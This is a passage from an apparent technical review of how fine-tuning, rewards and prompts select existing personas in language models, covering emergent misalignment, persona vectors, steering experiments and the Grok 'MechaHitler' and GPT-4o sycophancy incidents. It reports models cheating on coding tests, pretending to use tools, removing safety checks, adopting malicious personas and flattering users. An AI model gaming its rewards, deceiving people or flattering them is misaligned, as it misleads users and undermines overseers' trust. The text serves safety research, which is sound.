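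The researchers also tried to inoculate a model before the reward training by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, its answers described cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But once the model learned to cheat, its average on the nine measures rose from 0.298 to 0.432, a larger increase than without the documents. A sentence or two in the training prompt therefore worked better than 200 million tokens of earlier text.

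Another set of documents linked cheating to consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an act make it right or wrong. When a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions became more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. If so, how rewarding cheating changes a model's other behaviour depends on what the model already associates with cheating.

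Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used open models from the OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS families. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, these models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some runs. A prompt that asked for cheating led to the highest average misalignment, the opposite of inoculation's effect. But Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that low rates and wide error bars made this part of the study hard to interpret.

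OpenAI's Wang and colleagues tested an o3-mini model that had learned to cheat in about 80% of coding tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it more often pretended to have used tools it lacked and more often removed safety checks that blocked a goal. Cheating on a test is weaker evidence of a bad character than giving dangerous advice, so a milder change is not surprising. Anthropic's experiment included synthetic documents before the reward training, so its rewards were not the only new source of information about cheating.

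### Rank and the misaligned persona in Qwen2.5

Drake and Eberstadt tested more directly whether a small change to a model selects an existing persona because that is easier than building a new skill. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and varied the size (rank) of the adapter. If training had to build broad misalignment as a new ability, a larger adapter should produce at least as much of it as a smaller one. If training instead selects an existing persona, a larger adapter should produce less. A small adapter should bring out a persona that makes insecure code more likely, while a larger one has room to learn to write insecure code without changing anything else.

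The researchers asked each model the eight selected questions and collected 800 answers. They also measured how often it wrote insecure code.

| Rank of adapter | Misaligned answers, share of all | Misaligned answers, share of coherent prose | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The smallest adapter produced the most misalignment, though the model trained with it wrote hardly any insecure code. Averaged over several runs, 0.3% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning, compared with 3.4% with rank-32 adapters. When the starting model had no post-training, the rates were 0.06% after full fine-tuning and 1.8% with the adapters.

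This test is unusually direct because the starting model, the examples and therefore the amount of information available stayed the same, and only the way training could change the weights varied. In the terms used earlier, adopting the broad persona was a large change of low novelty, while learning only to write insecure code was a smaller change that required more new structure.

Drake and Eberstadt evaluated the model repeatedly during training to check whether full fine-tuning had brought out the persona at first and suppressed it later. No more than 0.75% of its answers were misaligned in any evaluation, even at step 11, when it still answered mostly in prose. Its rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67. The model seems to have learned to write insecure code without adopting the persona along the way.

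They also penalised full fine-tuning for moving the weights far from their starting values. Misalignment stayed at about 1% or less at every strength of penalty, while insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. Keeping the weight change small was therefore not enough to bring out the persona, so the form of the change must matter.

Across a whole large model, even a rank-1 adapter can store several times the information in the insecure code, so the smallest adapter did not lack "capacity" in the sense of storage. But it can add only one simple pattern of change to each weight matrix, which may be enough to strengthen a persona but too little to build a separate skill.

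The table has some weaknesses. Each rank had only one run, and the rate of insecure code does not rise steadily. At rank 64, only about 12% of the answers were prose, so the 3.1% figure is based on roughly 100 answers. The rank-1 model was less coherent than the others, with 79% of its answers passing the threshold compared with 93% at rank 64, so its training may have caused more general damage. However, only coherent answers could count as misaligned, and incoherence alone does not explain why those answers were harmful.

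To explain the result, Drake and Eberstadt estimated a persona direction, a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes misaligned from aligned answers. Pushing the original model in this direction made the insecure code easier to predict, so the model could lower its training loss by adopting the persona. After full fine-tuning, the push made almost no difference because the model had another way of producing the code. But the push also made secure code easier to predict, by about 70% as much, and training on secure code did not misalign the model. Most of the benefit therefore cannot be specific to misbehaviour.

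### Smaller models and other training data

The pattern did not appear in smaller versions of Qwen2.5. In the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so low rank alone is not enough to make a model misbehave. The effect also depends on something about the model, as expected if the adapter uses what the model learned in pretraining. Similarly, in the mathematics experiments, very small adapters achieved much more in the larger of two Qwen models.

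The smaller models also seem to have had a misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 7-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers about 24% of the time, and Turner and colleagues found the effect in still smaller models. The difference between model sizes probably arose because the smaller model did not connect insecure code with that persona. Pushing the 7-billion-parameter model towards the persona barely helped it predict the insecure code. The change between 14 and 32 billion parameters may also be less sudden than it looks, because a fixed threshold for misaligned answers can make gradual growth appear abrupt.

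Bad medical advice complicates the account of the larger model too. Full fine-tuning on it made 22% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers misaligned, so a model with room to learn a narrow skill won't necessarily learn it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that medical advice is closer to the misaligned persona than code is, and that a model fitting it adopts that persona whatever the training method. They found that how openly harmful the examples were could not explain the difference. Advice on extreme sports was the most explicitly harmful of four datasets but led to only 6.4% misaligned answers, compared with 21.7% for medical advice and 13.9% for financial advice. Their direct measure of distance was weak, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

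Results from other model families limit the conclusion further. Full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o in OpenAI's experiments. In Drake and Eberstadt's tests, Google's Gemma-2-27B learned to write roughly twice as much insecure code, but its rate of misaligned answers was only 1.7%, compared with 0.5% in the control, a difference that could be due to chance. The rank experiment is good evidence for selection in one model, but the boundary between narrow and broad learning may differ in other models.

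### The persona selection model

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic offer a general account of such results in *The persona selection model* (February 2026). They propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. To predict an example's effect, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

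This resembles the use of Bayes' rule in the theory above. Suppose the model initially gives odds of 1 to 999 that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to leave a security hole without mentioning it. Three insecure answers would make the odds about even, and six would raise the probability of malice to 99.9%. According to the persona selection model, inoculation prompting works because both programmers would be about equally likely to write insecure code if the user asked for it, so the odds would hardly change.

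Taken literally, the calculation implies that after 6,000 examples the model should assign essentially all probability to a malicious Assistant, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the selected questions only 20% of the time. This may be partly because a malicious character need not show malice in every answer. The examples also fit other characters, such as a careless programmer who means no harm. In OpenAI's experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, while the absurd advice led to more satirical answers. This would make sense if the absurd examples suggested a character who was joking more than one who was malicious.

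This explanation also accounts for changes in behaviour unrelated to malice. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance saying that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

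Developers who want a model to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say either that it has none or that it cannot reveal them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie, so the persona selection model predicts that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. The account also predicts that changing the characters in the pretraining text should change what post-training selects. Anthropic cites a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

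Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme they consider, a trained model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it has alien aims and only plays the Assistant. Between these extremes, training for user engagement might build a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one holds the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though no persona had it as a goal.

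An Anthropic experiment shows that post-training changes more than what the Assistant says. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the model will do a task it prefers or one it dislikes. They had the model continue the user's message, which meant predicting the result of the toss. In one version, it chose the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The pretrained model behind it usually gave each side about 50%. Apparently, either the Assistant's preferences influenced text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing, or post-training gave the model more general preferences.

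They expect that much longer post-training could create more behaviour that does not come from any persona. They add that their account did not obviously become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew considerably.

### Other explanations

Narrow training might instead teach a new general rule, such as "give the harmful answer", or create a new internal direction that pushes answers towards harm. A general rule can be short, which would explain the rank-1 adapter results and why the broad solution is easier. This explanation would also predict many of the same answers, since a model following such a rule would often sound like a villain. The references to DAN count against it, because a new rule would not supply an existing character's name. The variety of the results also counts against it. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code tended to mention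 violations of privacy or a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

Inoculation prompting does not clearly show whether a model has learned a rule or selected a persona. A model that always sees permission to cheat during training may learn to cheat only when it has permission. It would then behave well in tests without that prompt in either case. Drake and Eberstadt's results are consistent with this. When their training prompts presented the insecure code as a legitimate exercise, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, but the share of insecure code also fell, from about 28% to 10%.

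Nadaf frames the disagreement as one between inference and accumulation. In the inference account, as in the persona selection model, the model treats the training examples as evidence about their author. In the accumulation account, training strengthens whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes also affect other behaviour. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a fixed amount of bad data spread over four subjects. Misalignment rose by more than the subjects' separate effects and the greater variety of the data would explain. This favours inference, because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad character than the same amount on one.

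Nadaf's other results are less favourable. The first training step on insecure code made prepared misaligned answers more likely, relative to aligned ones, than the first step on the same code with an educational request did. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps had in common, and a step on ordinary chat had a larger effect than either. After 375 steps, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned with the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version. The educational request, which worked well as a control in GPT-4o, therefore failed here. Its effect may be too weak to detect in a model of this size, since Drake and Eberstadt also found that insecure code had little effect in such a model.

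Jeremiah Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning weakens the effects of earlier alignment training, moving the model back towards its less aligned pretrained state. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI note that brief fine-tuning can indeed weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless. But the loss of earlier alignment does not explain why models without safety training became as misaligned as ordinary ones in the experiments with example answers, and more misaligned in those with rewards. It also does not explain why low-rank adapters misaligned a Qwen2.5 model that had no post-training. Drake and Eberstadt also found that fine-tuning on secure and insecure code moved the post-trained model's internal activity back towards its pretrained state by about the same amount, but only insecure code strengthened the persona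 direction.

It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether training selected a persona the model already had or taught it a new rule. Nadaf's unmodified model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, but it may still have been able to play a villain, since models can do so when asked. To find out whether fine-tuning draws on that same persona, researchers have to compare the model's internal activity before and after training.

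## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can compare a model's internal activity before and after training. They can also alter that activity and see how the output changes, which helps explain how a change of a few bits can affect a whole answer.

### How a small change spreads

Most language models are transformers, in which every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that passes through dozens of layers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its own output to it. In a model with 32 layers, a change at layer 10 therefore affects the input to the 22 layers after it. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, can also carry the change to later tokens.

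The model's own text spreads the change further, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a mode always begins with a particular token, which the model picks 1% of the time. The odds on that token are 1 to 99, and making them even means multiplying them by 99, a shift in log-odds of

log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits.

The last layer gives every possible token a score, and adding 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) to this token's score has exactly that effect. If the model always stays in the mode after that opening and never enters it otherwise, the mode's share of whole answers also rises from 1% to 50%. No later probability has to change. The KL divergence between the new and old distributions of whole answers is

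0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits,

whether the answers have ten tokens or 10,000. This does require a stable mode. If the model had a 0.1% chance of leaving the mode at each token, it would still be in it after 1,000 tokens only 37% of the time.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a real case close to this example. They froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used outcome rewards to train a single list of numbers, which they added to the activations at one layer. Adding the numbers at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the original model and full training. No layers came after it to process the change, so the numbers could only alter the probabilities of output tokens, and their largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's average accuracy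 on six mathematics tests by 10 to 11 points, which was about three-quarters of the gain from the trained numbers and more than a third of the gain from full training. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the favoured first word was "Step". Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also the model that improved with random rewards and an irrelevant prompt, so it may be unusually easy to shift into a better way of answering.

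Full reward training usually changes more than the opening. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on outcome rewards. The team gave the original and each trained model the same text, written by the trained model, and compared their probabilities for each next token. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for one trained model and 98% for the other, so the original would usually have continued the trained model's text in much the same way. The differences were largest on average near the start of an answer, but some occurred throughout.

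The team also inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers, which gradually recovered the improvement, and the reverse swap removed it. Training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the original model. But even 2% of a 10,000-token answer is 200 positions, so the trained model may have learned a lot about which token to pick at each one.

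### Directions in activation space

Researchers often describe internal changes as movements along a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation itself. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages:

v = mean activation when the behaviour occurs − mean activation when it does not.

After scaling v to length one, they measure how far an activation h points along it by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, written ⟨h, v⟩. To strengthen the behaviour, they replace h with h + αv while the model runs, which is called steering. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes h the other way. Replacing h with h − ⟨h, v⟩v removes its component along v. For example, if h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then ⟨h, v⟩ = 3. Adding 2v gives (6.2, 1.6), whose component along v is 5, while removing the component gives (3.2, −2.4), whose component along v is zero.

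Researchers can also find directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Or they can train a direction itself, adjusting its numbers until it produces the output they want.

It would be good evidence that a mode existed before training if researchers could find its direction in the original model, and adding that direction there caused the same behaviour as in the trained model. Both results are needed. A model might use a direction to recognise sarcasm in a text but not to write sarcastically, and causing the behaviour is not enough if researchers built the direction specifically to produce it.

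### Personas

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI applied these methods to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active in nine versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad answers. They steered with 1,000 of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding any of the ten to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

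The feature with the strongest effect, the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and is also active on prompts that try to make a model break its rules by giving it a character to play. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or similar styles. Changes in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although these models gave no misaligned answers in the main test.

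In the case of fine-tuning on bad answers, these results pass both parts of the test, because the features existed in the original GPT-4o and caused misalignment there. But the original GPT-4o had already been through ordinary post-training, so the results do not show that steering the pretrained model would have the same effect. Naming one of 2.1 million features takes only 21 bits, which fits the idea of a large change with low novelty. However, no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour. For example, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors.

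*Persona Vectors* (2025) extends this approach to other traits, such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. According to Anthropic, it identifies a direction for each trait, and steering a model along that direction causes the matching behaviour. System prompts, examples in the prompt and training data can all shift a model along the same directions. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can use directions that prompts already activate. The direction for evil also breaks down into sparse autoencoder features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, all of which respond to pretraining text. This suggests that the direction originates in pretraining, but showing that it has the same causal effect in the pretrained model would require steering that model.

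Wang and colleagues also cite *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a few directions can describe a broad change in behaviour. If separately trained models converge on the same direction, it is more likely that the direction already existed in the original model. But training could also create the same new direction each time, so experiments on the original model are needed too.

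In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the full test on pretrained models. They had three post-trained models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Just 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction separated roles like the usual assistant from more fantastical ones. They then had the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B read the post-trained version's answers and repeated the analysis. The directions were nearly identical to those in the post-trained version, though some of the similarity may reflect the content of the text, which was the same for both models.

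The steering results are more informative. Lu and colleagues took the direction from the average role to the default assistant in post-trained models and added it to the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B. They then had these models complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions increasingly described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and mentioned religious purposes less often. So the direction already favoured helpful humans before post-training, and its association with being an AI seems to have come later. This supports the view that post-training selected an existing type of character and then changed it.

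During long conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, the models drifted away from the assistant persona. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the direction. A user's text can therefore move a model out of a mode, even though the model's own text can help keep it there.

### Steering pretrained models to reason

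In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to recreate reasoning models by steering their pretrained versions. For each pair of models, they used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step. They then trained one steering vector per category to make the pretrained model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.

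In the resulting hybrid, the pretrained model writes the answer. Whenever the two models prefer different next tokens, the reasoning model's activation selects a category, and the program adds the matching vector to the pretrained model's activation. The researchers measured

recovery = (hybrid score − pretrained score) / (reasoning score − pretrained score).

For the 32-billion-parameter model trained with rewards, the pretrained version scored 61.1% on MATH500, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap between the other two. Across four reward-trained models and three mathematics tests, the average recovery was about 76%, with steering on only 5% to 12% of tokens. Recovery was much lower for models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions. The paper gives an average of 11% for these, but that seems to include QwQ-32B,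 which had both kinds of training. The individual results for the four models trained only by imitation average about 8%.

The researchers also replaced parts of the method with random choices in two of the reward-trained pairs, where the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. With random vectors of the same size, the hybrids did worse than the pretrained models. Choosing categories at random cut recovery to between 20% and 28%. Random timing cut it to 28% in the larger model and below zero in the smaller one. The improvement therefore depended on which vectors the program used and when.

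This is good evidence that the pretrained models could carry out many of the necessary reasoning steps, but it meets the test only in part. Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens rather than finding them in the pretrained model's ordinary activity, and the timing of their use still came from the reasoning model. They conclude that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. But a good rule for when to backtrack could itself be a new ability, and the experiment does not show that the pretrained model had one.

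The small number of steered tokens does not establish the paper's claim that the interventions contain too little information to produce correct answers directly. In a 500-token answer with 30 steered positions, the choice of positions could carry about 160 bits, and the choice of one of 15 categories at each position could carry almost 120 more. A three-digit answer needs only about ten bits. This does not mean that the hybrid was copying, because the pretrained model would also need some way to turn those signals into an answer. A more direct check would be to hide the problem's key numbers from the reasoning model while it chose when to steer.

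In another experiment, the direction existed before training but did not yet have the same effect. Ward, Lin and colleagues (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025) studied backtracking in a Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They ran the pretrained Llama on the reasoning model's solutions and found a direction in the pretrained model's activations shortly before each instance of backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more. The pretrained model did not backtrack more when they added either this direction or a similar one from the reasoning model.

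Ward and colleagues conclude that training gave an existing direction a new use. Part of the mechanism was there before training but the behaviour was not, so this case falls between pure selection and learning from nothing. Their conclusion fits the low recovery that Venhoff and colleagues found for models trained by imitation. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that steering can increase or reduce backtracking in models of this kind, but steering only the trained models cannot show where the behaviour came from.

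Sinii and colleagues tested whether steering vectors from reward training still work when moved between related models. Vectors trained on pretrained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama gave the post-trained versions 55% to 94% of the gain they got from vectors trained on them directly. Vectors trained on the post-trained versions gave the pretrained versions only 28% to 38%. The pretrained models' vectors evidently affect something that survives post-training, while the post-trained models' vectors seem to depend partly on what post-training added.

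### Sparse changes to the weights

Reward training also leaves many weights almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training with rewards or preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% did. In two experiments, the researchers repeated the training but let only the previously changed weights change. On average, the resulting models performed at least as well as those trained without this restriction, and their weights were nearly the same.

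"The same" here means within 0.00001. The weights are stored in a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding could hide many small changes. Still, the contrast with supervised fine-tuning suggests that the type of training matters. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this contrast mainly to whether the training text resembles what the model already writes. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, without a policy gradient, about 91% of its weights stayed the same. Removing the KL penalty and a limit on update size made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

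As with deleting weights, a sparse change can still take many bits to specify. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, and an arbitrary list of the 14% that changed would take

671 billion × H(0.14) ≈ 390 billion bits,

or about 49 gigabytes, before recording any new values. The verdicts on correctness supplied at most 5.3 million bits, so almost all of that list must follow from the pretrained model and the rest of the training procedure. Conversely, a change to every weight can be very simple: "multiply every weight by 1.001" takes only a few words.

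Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the weight changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank in the models they checked, so a small LoRA adapter could not reproduce them exactly. But adapters with very few trained numbers can produce similar gains, so the improvement may not have needed such a complex change. Two training runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. This suggests that the starting model influences which weights change, but the overlap cannot show whether that model already had the resulting behaviour.

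### New attention heads

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) present evidence that post-training creates new mechanisms. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. For each model, they mapped a circuit, a small set of components that seems to account for the model's behaviour on a task. They called a head "emergent" if it appeared in the circuit only after training. Supervised fine-tuning added many emergent heads, most of which remained until the end of training. Training with rewards produced a smaller set, which appeared and disappeared as the model's score rose and fell.

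Training did not add any parts to the network, so these heads already existed in the original model. They may have had the same function there but played too small a role to enter the circuit. The researchers also mapped the two circuits using different text, which favoured the original model's typical answers in one case and the reasoning model's in the other, so some heads may differ because the text differed. Mapping both models on the same answers would better test whether a head gained a new function.

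Switching off emergent heads had mixed effects. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by imitation, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, while in the 7-billion-parameter version it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. The test has 30 problems, so these are differences of one problem and four problems. Park and colleagues also changed the strength of reward-trained heads in the original model, which had not had the reward training. Strengthening one group of heads by 30% raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 56% to 60%, but halving their strength raised it to 63%. These results make it hard to infer that the heads provide a specific new reasoning skill.

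Park and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly makes better use of existing pathways, while supervised fine-tuning adds more new ones. Their results for Llama-3.2 fit this less well, because reward training brought many more heads into its circuits. They suggest that this model was weaker at mathematics and had to learn a broader set of skills. If so, whether reward training mainly selects existing skills or teaches new ones may depend on how much the model could already do.

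### Whether steering creates the behaviour

Steering can also force a model into a state that it would never reach on its own. This is a particular concern when researchers train the vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues did. If each vector has 4,096 numbers and each number can store two bits, as measured for adapters, 15 vectors could hold about 120,000 bits. That is probably too little to build mathematical ability from scratch, but it may be enough to add habits that the original model lacked.

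Even a direction found by subtracting averages can have artificial effects if researchers add too much of it. When Lu and colleagues steered models very far from the assistant persona, some began to write mystical, theatrical prose. This style may come from a persona learned in pretraining, or it may be how the network behaves under unusual activations. Ward and colleagues found that random noise also made their reasoning model write "Wait" more often, although their backtracking direction had a much larger effect. Comparisons with random directions can rule out that any disturbance would produce the effect, but not that a trained vector builds a new behaviour.

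More limited interventions reduce the problem. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes an activation h only when its component along the assistant direction v falls below a typical value τ. It then adds (τ − ⟨h, v⟩)v to bring that component back to τ. On prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers, capping cut the rate of such answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of ability. Because capping kept activations within their normal range along the assistant direction, it is better evidence that the direction matters in ordinary use. It does not show that the direction came from pretraining, because the researchers capped only post-trained models.

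Ordinary prompts avoid artificial activations. Adding "To" improved the original Qwen model's answers without directly changing its weights or internal activity, so the model must already have been able to give the better answers. For many behaviours, though, researchers do not know a suitable prompt. Anthropic also warns that if features reused from pretraining are easier to interpret than new ones, studies of model internals will overstate how much post-training reuses.

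## Cases from deployed systems

Prompts and rewards also change the behaviour of commercial chatbots, sometimes in ways their developers did not intend. In three cases the developer published an explanation. These cases help show whether the findings above hold outside the laboratory, because they involve the prompts and rewards that companies use, at a scale no academic experiment reaches. But they are poor experiments, because the companies often changed several things at once, and outsiders cannot rerun the training or compare the models from before and after.

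### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of the social network X can get a reply from it by writing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

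xAI explained the episode a few days later in a statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model began adding an outdated set of instructions to Grok's input. xAI disabled the bot on X about 16 hours later. The company said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, and that the fault affected no other service using its Grok models.

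The instructions had 11 lines and about 190 words. Several lines were harmless, such as those about leaving out links and replying in the language of the post. xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post. The third was an instruction to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

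Those three lines contain about 55 words, or roughly 70 tokens. Specifying them takes about 1,100 bits at 16 bits per token, or about 200 bits at the three bits per token of typical text. They included an instruction to match the thread Grok was replying to, so the users' posts also supplied information. xAI found that Grok reinforced whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. In an extremist thread, then, the instructions led Grok to imitate the character it found in the users' posts.

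If xAI's explanation is right, this is the clearest of the three cases of selection. The same weights produced both the usual Grok and the extremist one, so the model must already have been able to write such posts, and the added text only brought them out. But because xAI gave the model no rewards and changed no weights, we cannot tell whether a small reward would have brought out the same extremist mode or made it last without the instructions. We also cannot tell whether the mode came from pretraining or post-training, since a deployed chatbot has usually been through both.

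The evidence that the weights stayed the same is xAI's own statement. The company published the instructions and the times, but not the results of its ablations. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". PolitiFact reports that over the same weekend the company also changed Grok's public system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The new version instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. These lines may have contributed to the posts. If they did, the count of bits would be higher, but the case for selection would not be affected, because these lines are also only text.

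New weights would matter more. Other services had no trouble, but this is only partial evidence against new weights, because those services had neither the added instructions nor the hostile threads. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, the researcher Messing suggests that Grok's pretraining data could have become more hateful over time, but says it is hard to be sure without knowing what the data contain. The article adds that a gradual change in the data would not explain a sudden change in behaviour after a single update.

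Short instructions changed some of Grok's answers more than others. *The New York Times* put political questions to successive versions, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The Decoder attributes most of the changes to simple prompt edits, which suggests that some of Grok's tendencies are much harder to shift by prompt than others.

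A newer model, Grok 4, later also used the name "MechaHitler", this time because of web search results. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and picked up the viral story about its predecessor. xAI again responded by editing the prompt.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that involved further training. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

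In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback while adjusting the model's default personality. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

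OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and their relative weights determine how much each one counts. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". A made-up example shows why a modest change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.6 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has weight *w* and the primary reward has weight 1 − *w*, the overall advantage of flattery is

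0.6w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.2.

This is −0.04 when *w* is 0.2 and +0.04 when *w* is 0.3. By the reweighting formula above, with a KL penalty of β = 0.01, training divides the odds of flattery by e⁴ ≈ 55 in the first case and multiplies them by 55 in the second. Choosing between the two weights takes one bit, and that choice would determine whether a model that flattered in 10% of its answers before training did so in 0.2% or 86% of them afterwards.

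The real feedback reward supplied an unknown amount of information, because OpenAI did not say how many ratings it used, how much weight it gave them or how long training lasted. OpenAI probably trained a second model to predict ratings, since users could not have rated the new answers that GPT-4o wrote during training. A million ratings could supply up to a million bits to this second model, though it would need very few of them to learn that users like agreement. The fresher data could have supplied many more bits, and OpenAI did not publish separate results for each change. It described its explanation as an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

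The two accounts also leave it unclear whether OpenAI had used the ratings in training before the update. In the first, OpenAI wrote as if it already did, while in the second it described a reward that the update introduced. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in another way, such as choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning.

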